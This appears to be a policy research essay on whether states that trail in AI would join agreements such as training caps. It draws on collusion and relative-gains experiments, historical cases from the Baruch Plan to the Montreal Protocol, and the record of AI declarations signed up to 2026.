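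Sonntag and Zizzo (2014), in *Institutional Authority and Collusion*, call this contrast the "collusion puzzle" and propose that hierarchy explains part of it. In their experiment, firms restricted output more when they left production decisions to middle managers who deferred to an authority, and the authority nudged them informally. The effect appeared with four firms as well as two. Governments are hierarchies too, and an official whose minister has told the ministry to respect a training cap doesn't keep reconsidering the benefits of cheating.

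Talking does less to remove the risk that someone in a large group will cheat anyway. Martinez-Martinez and Normann separate this risk from the incentives. Extra players may make cooperation unprofitable even for someone who trusts the others, or they may leave it profitable but riskier. Suppose a state thinks each partner has an independent 90% chance of complying with a cap. The chance that all its partners comply is 90% with one partner, 66% with four, and 14% with nineteen. If one violation would ruin the agreement, the state might refuse to join the group of twenty even though each partner would probably comply.

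### How much people mind a rival's gain

In a 1971 experiment, the psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues had people divide rewards between their own group and another. When the largest reward for their own group meant an equal reward for the other, many chose a smaller reward that put their group ahead. Suppose the choice is between 10 points for each group and 8 points for one's own group with 4 for the other. In Grieco's formula, anyone who chooses the second option has a sensitivity to relative gains, k, above 0.5.

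Rousseau (2002), in *Motivations for Choice*, found that people's concern for relative gains varied with their beliefs, the opponent and the situation. They often followed another rule instead, such as fairness. Some tried to beat the other side when there were gains to divide but considered only their own result when there were losses. If governments behave similarly, a lagging state may worry less about the leader's advantage in an agreement to prevent a disaster than in one that divides the income from AI, even if the leader would gain the same from both.

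The best evidence on public attitudes comes from trade. In *How Much is One American Worth?* (2020), Mutz and Lee surveyed representative samples of 2,350 Americans and 2,000 Canadians. Each person read about one trade agreement, in which either the home country gained jobs and its trading partner lost them, the partner gained and the home country lost, or both gained. Mutz and Lee also varied the number of jobs, up to a thousand jobs abroad for each job at home.

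People in both countries preferred gains at home. Two versions had the home country gaining and differed only in whether the partner gained or lost. A public that wanted to gain more than its partner would have preferred the version in which the partner lost. Americans on average supported both versions equally, which corresponds to a k of about 0. Canadians preferred the version in which both countries gained, so their k was below 0.

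The American average combines two opposing responses. Months before the experiment, half of the Americans had indicated that trade reduced jobs at home and increased them abroad, compared with 27% of Canadians. These Americans liked the agreement slightly less when both countries gained, while the other half liked it more. Mutz and Lee also cite a 2008 experiment by Felicia Pratto and Demis Glasford in which Americans valued American and foreign lives equally except when the two countries' outcomes were in competition.

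This fits Powell's view that concern for relative gains comes from the situation. It also suggests that a public used to hearing about an "AI race" would object more to a rival's gains than one used to hearing about shared danger. The evidence for this second point is weaker. Mutz and Lee randomly assigned the agreements people saw but couldn't assign their beliefs, so something else about people who see trade as a contest may explain their answers.

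The trading partner was also unnamed, and jobs have no direct military use. Americans in 2013 who didn't mind "a country that we trade with" gaining jobs might well have minded China gaining access to an unreleased AI model.

### From students to governments

Hafner-Burton warns in *Elite Decision-Making and International Law* that most behavioural research on international law relies on students or the general public, because decision makers are very hard to recruit. The few studies that reach them suggest that differences between individuals matter. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) used games and a survey about trade to study why some decision makers prefer large agreements and others small clubs. They found that the patience and strategic reasoning of people with key roles in negotiating and ratifying treaties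 influenced which designs they favoured. Two officials with the same briefing on an AI treaty could therefore disagree about how many states should be in it.

Student experiments are best at isolating causes. Hanaki and Masiliūnas could add firms while keeping the incentives fixed, which historians of treaties cannot do. However, their participants earned 14.20 euros on average, and a student who trusts the wrong partner loses very little, while a government might suffer from the same mistake for decades. Governments also have intelligence services, inspectors, and ministries that disagree with one another. The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over to governments than its size.

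Cartels involve real money and long relationships, but their members have to hide their cooperation from the law, while members of a treaty can inspect one another openly. Surveys of the public are most useful for judging how much public opinion limits a democratic government, especially if a parliament must ratify the agreement, but they are a poor guide to what the Chinese government would sign.

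### An experiment on AI agreements

No published experiment seems to have varied the number of parties to an AI agreement, and no survey seems to have asked officials in lagging states about specific membership terms. Claims about how many members an AI treaty should have therefore rest on theory, evidence from other kinds of treaties, and experiments in which students played the role of firms.

A direct test could show officials and members of the public in several lagging states a proposed agreement and ask whether their government should join. It would need at least one close follower and several distant ones. The researchers would vary the terms independently:

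| What changes | Versions | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| Number of members | 2, 5, 20 or 100 | Whether numbers matter by themselves |
| Members able to build frontier models | 2 or 5 | Snidal's prediction about rivals |
| Leader's gain, with the respondent's own country gaining the same | Equal or larger | Concern for relative gains |
| Own benefit as membership grows | Fixed or shrinking | Whether falling returns explain the effect of numbers |
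| What happens if the country refuses | Others go ahead, or no agreement | Free riding |

The two-member versions would have to leave out the combination with five frontier states. Each benefit should be concrete, such as three months' early access to the leader's models, so that respondents don't fill in their own assumptions. Afterwards, respondents would estimate how many members would cheat and say whether they expected the leader to use its advantage against their country. Their answers would help separate fear of cheating from fear of relative gains.

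If concern for relative gains matters, support should fall when the leader's gain increases and the gain to the respondent's country stays the same. If Snidal is right, it should fall less when five members can build frontier models than when only two can. If respondents consider only the leader, the drop should be the same in both cases.

The second comparison needs a large sample. Detecting a fall in support from 60% to 50% takes about 780 people by the usual statistical standards. Detecting a ten-point difference between two such falls takes about four times as many, roughly 3,100. Researchers could recruit that many members of the public, but not that many treaty negotiators. Three hundred officials who each judged ten agreements would supply 3,000 judgements, although ten answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of ten people.

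A laboratory game could add real consequences. One player would start ahead, and in each round every player would choose between restraint and racing, with a small chance that racing wiped out everyone's earnings. The experimenters would vary the number of players, the leader's head start and the chance of catching a cheat. They would also compare participants paid for their own points with participants paid for finishing ahead. If players paid only for their own points still refused deals that favoured the leader, the experimenters could let the leader offer a side payment and see whether the refusals stopped.

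## How lagging states answered earlier arms and technology agreements

Governments have faced this choice before, with their security at stake. The Soviet Union, France, China and India each refused an arms agreement between 1946 and 1996 that would have kept them behind states with better weapons. But Japan accepted a smaller navy in 1922, most of the world gave up the option of nuclear weapons after 1968, and China and India joined a treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals once richer members offered to pay. Researchers can use archives and treaty texts to compare the reasons these governments gave with what they were trying to get.

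### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to give them up under international control. In his speech, which Atomic Archive publishes as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb.

Under Baruch's plan, an international authority would run every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium supply onward, and license the rest. Once the authority was working and members had agreed on punishments, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its knowledge. The authority would also promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and spread its plants around the world. An earlier American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, had relied more on openness and cooperation than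 on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch insisted on swift penalties and wanted no state to be able to veto them in the Security Council.

The order of steps in the Baruch Plan was a problem for the Soviet Union. One of the first tasks of the proposed international authority would be to survey the world's uranium, while American disarmament would come later. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, complained about this at the time. He thought the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue.

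Suppose the Soviet Union would have gained 2 points from the completed plan, but lost 4 if it revealed its secrets and the United States then backed out. It should have joined only if it thought the United States was more than two-thirds likely to finish. A state behind in AI would face a similar calculation in any agreement that required it to open its laboratories first.

OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, recounts that five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order of Baruch's plan. A treaty would ban atomic weapons first, and measures to enforce it would come only afterwards. The United States would then have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

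The Soviet position softened during the autumn of 1946. The historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose verification altogether. In November Molotov suggested calling for permanent inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed within two days. By December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make some day-to-day decisions by majority vote, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, a collection of that year's newspaper reports.

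These concessions gave up little. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin opposed foreign inspection missions on Soviet territory, and they doubt that Moscow could have accepted any scheme open enough to reassure Washington. On 30 December the commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable from that day, *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs* (1946), lists Gromyko's objections. He said that the report didn't place control clearly within the Security Council system, that its veto proposals amounted to rewriting the UN Charter, and that a ban on the weapons should come first. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The following March, Gromyko told the council that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in a nation's internal affairs,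 according to the newspaper report *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed* (Papers Past).

Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the US plan for international control of atomic energy. Holloway thinks that Stalin and Molotov prepared their counterproposals carefully to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly, but that doesn't mean they wanted an agreement. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman wouldn't either.

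Relative gains explain this refusal best. Many American officials believed that the monopoly gave them power to coerce, so the Soviet government had grounds to fear it. But Zaidi and Dafoe find that Stalin wasn't especially afraid of the bomb or an arms race, and that he expected to catch up. This confidence influenced his decision as much as fear did. Distrust also contributed, since he had to doubt that the Americans would carry out the last stage. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that several causes were each enough to produce the failure.

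The United States had little interest in improving its offer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too primitive to copy the bomb soon. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

### France, China and the Partial Test Ban

The next major proposal, a ban on all nuclear tests, came after both superpowers had large arsenals. They negotiated for six years but couldn't agree on how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. When the American diplomat Averell Harriman promised that inspectors would not spy, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied that nobody can stop a mouse from going for the cheese. Fearon quotes this exchange to show that even the Soviet objection to inspectors came from distrust of American promises.

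In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. Each side could detect a banned test from outside the other's territory and respond with its own tests, so the treaty needed no inspectors.

When the Partial Test Ban Treaty was signed in August 1963, the two superpowers had each exploded more than 200 nuclear devices. France had exploded its first in 1960, and China would explode its first 14 months after the signing. Testing in the open air was the simplest way to develop a new weapon, so the treaty would have held these newcomers back more than the leaders.

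The US government considered offering France technology in return for signing the nuclear test ban. In *Memorandum from Ball to President Kennedy, July 22*, Under Secretary of State George Ball summarized others' arguments for the offer. They argued that President Charles de Gaulle would sign only if he received the technology he would otherwise get from testing, and that the Soviet Union might use continued French testing as an excuse to withdraw. Ball himself foresaw many difficulties with the offer.

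Kennedy mentioned possible nuclear assistance in a letter to de Gaulle. He and his advisers decided not to make the wording more precise, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*. They also planned to ask the Soviet government not to comment if de Gaulle refused. De Gaulle refused at a press conference on 29 July, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*. He argued that the treaty changed little because the superpowers would keep the weapons they had.

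*Cold War*, a Time article from that summer, described France as the only other power close to having its own nuclear force. Time reported that the United States was willing to share its know-how if France accepted some form of multilateral deterrent, a nuclear force under shared control. In *A Further Nuclear Offer to General De Gaulle*, Ball (1963) advised Kennedy that de Gaulle would accept help only without political conditions, and that help on those terms would damage American interests in Europe.

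None of the usual explanations quite fits France. The treaty was easy to monitor, and France had no reason to fear an American attack. There was some hard bargaining over terms, but the United States wanted a say over French weapons, and France wanted those weapons largely so as not to depend on the United States. A state far behind in AI might have the same objection to an offer of access to American models that the US government could later withdraw.

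China received no comparable offer. John Pastore, an American senator, hoped the treaty might give the Chinese a "moral inhibition" against testing. The Chinese government saw the treaty as an attempt to stop China from testing. It complained in a note that the treaty restricted countries without nuclear weapons but could not restrict the United States, as the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Nuclear Blackmail* (1963). On 7 August, the Chinese ambassador in Warsaw told his American counterpart that the nuclear powers could use the treaty to consolidate their monopoly, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963). In September, Premier Zhou Enlai said the treaty left the United States freer to threaten other countries while tying those countries' "hands and feet", according to remarks published by the Wilson Center.

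China also refused to rely on its ally, the Soviet Union, which had promised it a sample bomb in 1957 and withdrawn the promise two years later. According to a summary in the University of Maryland's digital archive, China argued that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear power of a single socialist state.

China answered this limited treaty on 31 July by calling for the destruction of all nuclear weapons and a conference of the world's heads of government, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. China gave up nothing by proposing this, because the nuclear powers were certain to decline. After its first test, on 16 October 1964, the government said in a statement, also in the Wilson Center's archive, that American threats had forced it to build the bomb and that the 1963 treaty was "a big fraud".

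Fear of relative gains fits China's case well, though the evidence comes mostly from what China told other governments. It complained that a monopoly would leave it exposed to a hostile power, and its tests were consistent with that complaint. It showed no concern about cheating.

More than a hundred states joined the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union in signing the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, though most had no nuclear programme to give up. According to Time magazine, most signed for their own political purposes. East Germany wanted recognition as a sovereign state, and Israel wanted to look as peaceful as Egypt while it worked on a bomb. The treaty also survived the refusal of France and China to sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but the Soviet Union never used either as a reason to leave.

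### India and the Comprehensive Test Ban

France and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, in September 1996. France had finished its last series of tests that January, and China had held its last test in July. Both governments had rejected an earlier, partial ban while they were developing their weapons, and they accepted a complete ban once they no longer needed to test.

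India was now the state that would be left behind. It had exploded one device, in 1974, while the five recognised nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that India would not sign an unequal treaty. She wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming by a fixed date, and objected that they could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. India had too little test data to do the same.

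A cap on the computing power used for training could have a similar effect. Finke notes that it would not stop AI development, because better data and algorithms would continue to improve the models. A leader that was also ahead in data and algorithms could keep advancing under the cap, while the follower would lose the simplest way to catch up.

India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had to agree. Its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, including India, which considered this requirement an attempt to coerce it. The requirement was meant to include every country with nuclear technology, but it gave each of them a veto, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

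India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998. In a letter to President Bill Clinton that the *New York Times* obtained, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee justified the tests by citing a nuclear state on India's border, meaning China, and that state's help for Pakistan. In public, India had mostly accused the nuclear powers as a group of discrimination. The letter suggests that India was comparing itself with a particular rival, so relative gains are again the best explanation.

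The United States imposed sanctions, but India suffered little in the long run. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to trade with India even though it had joined neither the test ban nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's leaders can't have counted on that agreement in 1996, but later governments could learn from it that holding out may work.

### Japan and the Washington Naval Treaty

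In 1921, Japan was in a weaker position than any of these states because it could expect to fall further behind. It had the world's third-largest navy, after Britain and the United States, and was spending nearly a third of its national budget on it, but the United States was building ships that Japan could not afford to match.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of capital ships, the largest warships, and Japan 315,000 tons, or 60% of the American level. Japan's navy had asked for 70% because its planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. A 70% ratio would have kept the American fleet just below that threshold, at 1.43 times the size of Japan's, but the 60% ratio put it above, at 1.67 times.

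Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to 60% of America's in return for limits on American and British bases in the Pacific. The United States agreed not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain accepted a similar limit at Hong Kong. Without strong bases nearby, an American fleet of any size would have trouble fighting in Japanese waters. The United States gave up little, because Congress was unwilling to pay for the bases anyway. Japan also kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, which the Americans had wanted it to scrap.

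The American negotiators had the unusual advantage of knowing, from Japanese telegrams their codebreakers had read, that Tokyo had authorised its delegates to settle for 60% if they had to. The conference took less than three months, consistent with bargaining theory, which predicts quick agreement when one side knows the other's limit.

Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation to the Washington Naval Conference, told his ministry in a private message that Japan could not fight without money, and that the only country able to lend it enough was the United States, its most likely enemy. He signed because he cared a great deal about relative strength, and an arms race would have left Japan with less than the 60% of American capital ship tonnage that the treaty allowed.

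Many of his officers never accepted this. The treaty left smaller warships almost unrestricted, so the competition moved to cruisers. A second treaty in 1930 limited those as well and caused a political crisis in Tokyo. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, opponents of the limits prevailed. Japan demanded equality, failed to get it, and in December 1934 gave the two years' notice that the first treaty required. All the limits expired at the end of 1936.

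Events supported Katō's judgement. In 1941 Japanese planners estimated that their fleet was about 70% as strong as the American one, but that American shipbuilding would cut that ratio to about 30% by 1944. That forecast gave Japan a reason to attack soon. The treaty had protected Japan's position for 14 years, until the Japanese government stopped believing that an unrestricted race would be worse.

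The United States also gave up ships it could have finished. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, observes that arms control generally doesn't happen when it would limit powerful states. The Washington treaty is a partial exception, helped by a Congress that wanted to save money.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the core of a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. It would have permanently barred all but five countries from having them. Many of the states without nuclear weapons, including allies of both superpowers, called this discriminatory and asked for something in return.

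Some of the countries that objected to the draft Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had bargaining power. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of them could build a bomb within a decade, as Stafford and Trager recount in a case study. The superpowers revised the draft from the second half of 1967. Article III now required that inspections avoid hampering members' economic development, Article IV obliged members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and Article VI committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament, without setting a date. The UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

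The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fairly clear case of hard bargaining. The states without nuclear weapons objected to the terms, obtained better ones, and mostly signed. Stafford and Trager see it as an example of their Goldilocks effect, since the gap between the leading and lagging states was neither too small nor too large.

It is less certain how much civilian technology influenced states' decisions to join. Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States was not committed in 1968 to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. If states could get reactors without joining, reactors were a weak reason to join. Gibbons, whom they also cite, finds that most major suppliers began to require membership in non-proliferation agreements only after India's 1974 nuclear explosion,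 several years after the treaty was written, and that some states then joined to get the technology.

States had other reasons to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some, such as West Germany, could rely on American protection, which Trager thinks eased their worries about giving up the option of a bomb. A country also gained if its neighbours gave up the same option. Argentina and Brazil stayed out for decades while each watched the other's nuclear programme. They agreed to inspect each other in 1991, and joined the treaty in 1995 and 1998 respectively. A state far behind in AI may likewise care more about whether its regional rivals join an agreement than about the American lead.

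In 1963 Kennedy warned of a large increase in the number of nuclear states within a decade. There are nine today, although about 40 countries are able to build the weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is not the only reason, and its exchange of technology had a drawback, since some studies find that states which received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea did, but announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

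### China, India and the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Industrial countries had released most of these chemicals. China and India used very little per person but expected to use much more as their citizens bought refrigerators. Their factories could make CFCs, but Western chemical companies owned most of the substitutes.

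The original Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year. China and India still did not sign. They argued that the countries that had damaged the ozone layer should pay to repair it and share the technology for making substitutes. Since the ozone layer protects everyone, they could also benefit from other states' cuts without making their own.

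Two provisions changed this calculation. Members had agreed to stop importing CFCs, and later products containing them, from non-members, which threatened any non-member that hoped to export refrigerators. Then, in London in June 1990, they created a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

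The trade restrictions made staying out less attractive and the fund made joining more attractive, so both helped to satisfy the participation constraint. The amended text also acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on receiving the money and technology, which gave them a justification for not complying if the donors stopped paying. China and India could delay joining because they could free ride, and they used the delay to bargain for better terms. Relative gains hardly mattered, because refrigerants have little military use.

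Every UN member has since joined the Montreal Protocol. The most serious known violation began after 2012, when factories in eastern China secretly produced a banned CFC. Scientists noticed that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the excess emissions to that region. Emissions fell again after China acted against the producers.

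### Refusals and acceptances compared

| Case and decision | Gap at the time | What the agreement would have fixed | Offer to the lagging state | Stated reason | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1946: refused | Several years from a bomb | Soviet lack of a bomb, at least until the last stage | Eventual American disarmament, peaceful technology | Veto, sovereignty, wrong order of steps | Relative gains, with confidence in catching up |
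| France, 1963: refused | Three years after its first test | Its reliance on underground tests | A hint of nuclear help, with conditions | The superpowers would keep their arsenals | Unwillingness to depend on an ally |
| China, 1963: refused | 14 months from its first test | Its lack of a tested bomb | Nothing | The treaty protected a monopoly | Relative gains |
| India, 1996: refused | One test, against more than 2,000 | Its lack of test data | Nothing specific | No date for disarmament | Relative gains, mainly towards China |
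| Japan, 1922: accepted, left from 1936 | Third-largest navy, outbuilt by the United States | 60% of American tonnage | No new American bases nearby | It could be secure at lower cost | Relative gains, with a worse gap expected in a race |
| Non-nuclear states, 1968: most accepted | From a few years to no programme at all | A permanent lack of nuclear weapons | Civilian technology, a promise of disarmament talks | The first draft was discriminatory | Hard bargaining |
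| China and India, 1987: waited, then accepted | No substitutes of their own | Low use of CFCs | Money, technology, extra time | Polluters should pay | Free riding, then hard bargaining |

All four refusers already had nuclear weapons or were within a few years of testing one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than three years after the vote on Baruch's plan. But not every state close to a bomb refused. West Germany and Japan could also have built one, and both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They had American protection, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1946 and China lacked in 1963.

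China and India both responded to a nuclear test ban by demanding nuclear disarmament. If a state close behind the leaders in AI responded to a specific training cap by calling for a total ban or a new world body with equal rights, its negotiating partners would have reason to suspect that it was refusing the cap. They could check by asking what it would accept in the meantime.

Like the states that refused earlier agreements, China is close behind in AI and already building what a cap would limit. Japan's decision suggests that such a state might still sign if it expected to fall further behind otherwise. If tighter American chip rules convinced Chinese leaders that the gap would grow, they could see a cap that held it at seven months as protection. They would probably want to leave the agreement once they expected to do better without it.

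Fear of cheating is not the main explanation in any of these cases, partly because such fear often prevents serious talks, a selection bias Fearon warned about. The superpowers, for example, dropped underground tests from the 1963 treaty because they could not agree on how to monitor them.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and they aren't independent. China and India each appear in two, and five concern nuclear weapons or the tests used to develop them. The cases are also famous, usually because the stakes were high or the outcome was dramatic, so the sample leaves out dull technical agreements that lagging states joined without complaint. A larger sample, such as the 86 agreements that Finke cites from a study of withdrawal clauses, would give a fairer picture of how often states refuse.

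Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know much more about American decisions in the 1940s than about Soviet ones. They also treat the Baruch Plan as a single case whose outcome one large shock might have changed, and they find the details of officials' reasoning more informative than the final result.

The earlier treaties limited things that outsiders could count or detect. Inspectors could measure a battleship, instruments could pick up a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, and air samples revealed illegal CFC emissions. Satellites may be able to find a large data centre, but they can't show how capable the models inside it are. Developers can also improve an AI model without adding chips, whereas a warhead stays roughly as powerful as it was when inspectors counted it.

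The AI gap is also shorter, at seven months. The Baruch Plan negotiations lasted about that long, and the comprehensive test ban talks took more than two years. A government that began AI talks close behind the leader might have caught up, or fallen much further behind, by the time it had to sign.

France and China could stop nuclear testing in 1996 because they already had enough nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that more nuclear weapons add little once a state can retaliate after any attack, and that nobody has identified a similar point for AI. If there isn't one, a lagging state that refuses an AI agreement until it has caught up may never feel safe enough to sign.

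Governments also owned the bombs and battleships, whereas private firms build most frontier AI. A president who agrees to a training cap must still make several companies obey it, and those companies can lobby against the treaty or move work abroad. The Montreal Protocol is the closest precedent, because private firms made the CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986 and stood to earn money from the substitutes. A shared testing scheme might similarly win over AI developers if passing the tests helped them sell their models, but a cap on training would leave them with no replacement product.

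## Which states have signed AI declarations

No government has yet had to accept or refuse a treaty that caps AI training, so AI has no equivalent of the refusals of 1946 or 1963. Since 2023, governments have issued a series of declarations, none legally binding, that endorse principles, call on developers to test their models, or promise to share information. Most signatories are distant followers, while the United States and China have each stayed out of more than half of the main declarations. This pattern doesn't fit the idea that states that are behind generally refuse to join agreements. If they did, the United States would have signed most of the declarations, and China and the distant followers would be missing.

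### Who signed what

The table counts every state except the United States and China as a distant follower, including Britain and France.

| Declaration | United States | China | Distant followers | What signatories endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | 26 | Recognition of catastrophic risks, further summits |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | About 60 | General principles for military AI |
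| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | 57 | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| A Coruña, on military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 45, of which 35 at the summit | Human responsibility, testing, training of personnel |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | 87 | Wider access to AI, trusted systems |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 20 | Mandatory testing before release, a possible international institution |
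| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | 6 | Independent testing, alerts about serious incidents |

The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted for a limited number of invited governments. In it, twenty-eight countries and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits moved away from that subject. Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* points out that the organisers dropped "safety" from the title in Seoul, then chose "action" as the theme in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi.

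Governments and AI companies had agreed that the February 2025 Paris summit would define thresholds of unacceptable risk, according to TVC News. The summit instead produced a general statement, and Anthropic called the event a "missed opportunity". The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the statement, including China and India, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission.

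The New Delhi Declaration has the longest list of endorsers. The original 88 were 86 countries and two international organisations (Business Today, *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration*, 2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days (IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026), bringing the total to 89 countries, still fewer than half of the world's states.

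On 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña signed its declaration. The official list of signatories in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45 countries and does not include India.

Norway and Finland launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission as signatories. Stanciuc noted the next day in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that Britain, France, Japan, India and the two AI powers were absent.

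France then hosted a smaller meeting on 9 November. Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined it in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

### American objections

American officials have stated their reasons openly. At the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could hold the industry back, as ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports. In September 2026, President Trump told the United Nations that Washington would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Days later, after agreeing with Xi Jinping on a hotline for AI incidents, he said of deeper cooperation, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." The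 Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports both of Trump's remarks.

The change of government in 2025 explains more of the American record than the size of the country's lead in AI does. Trump's explanation resembles Stafford and Trager's model, in which a leader that is far ahead prefers to keep its discoveries to itself. But the United States was also ahead in 2023 and 2024, when the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul blueprint and a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law.

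The fullest American case against AI treaties came out two weeks before the Paris summit. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, make three main arguments:

- If the United States accepts limits, other countries will use the time to catch up or overtake it. McBride and Thierer think that numerous countries are already working together to "hamstring" American AI.
- Rivals would cheat. To catch them, inspectors would need deep access to models, data and code, which neither companies nor governments are likely to grant.
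- Nobody agrees on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. A treaty that restricted what models may do could also restrict speech that the US Constitution protects.

The first argument is about relative gains and the second about cheating. Both are serious objections to a training cap, but much weaker reasons to refuse the declarations in the table, which do not limit what an American company may build. McBride and Thierer think dialogue on AI safety is wise, but object to binding constraints.

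A government may decline to sign a harmless text because it fears that a binding one will follow. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council in September that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This fear helps explain why the same administration endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes as a set of voluntary principles, but did not join the Call for Control seven months later. The Call's signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

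### China's choices

China and the United States have signed the same number of the seven declarations, but not all the same ones. China refused to sign the Seoul blueprint, which the United States signed, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, which China signed.

China is open to international oversight in principle. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework" and said that the UN had an important role. He also attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology. He was referring to Pax Silica, the American-led grouping that aims to make supply chains for chips and AI less dependent on China. The complaint would also apply to the Call for Control and the Paris Call, since Western governments organised both, but not to Bletchley, which China signed even though Britain organised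 it.

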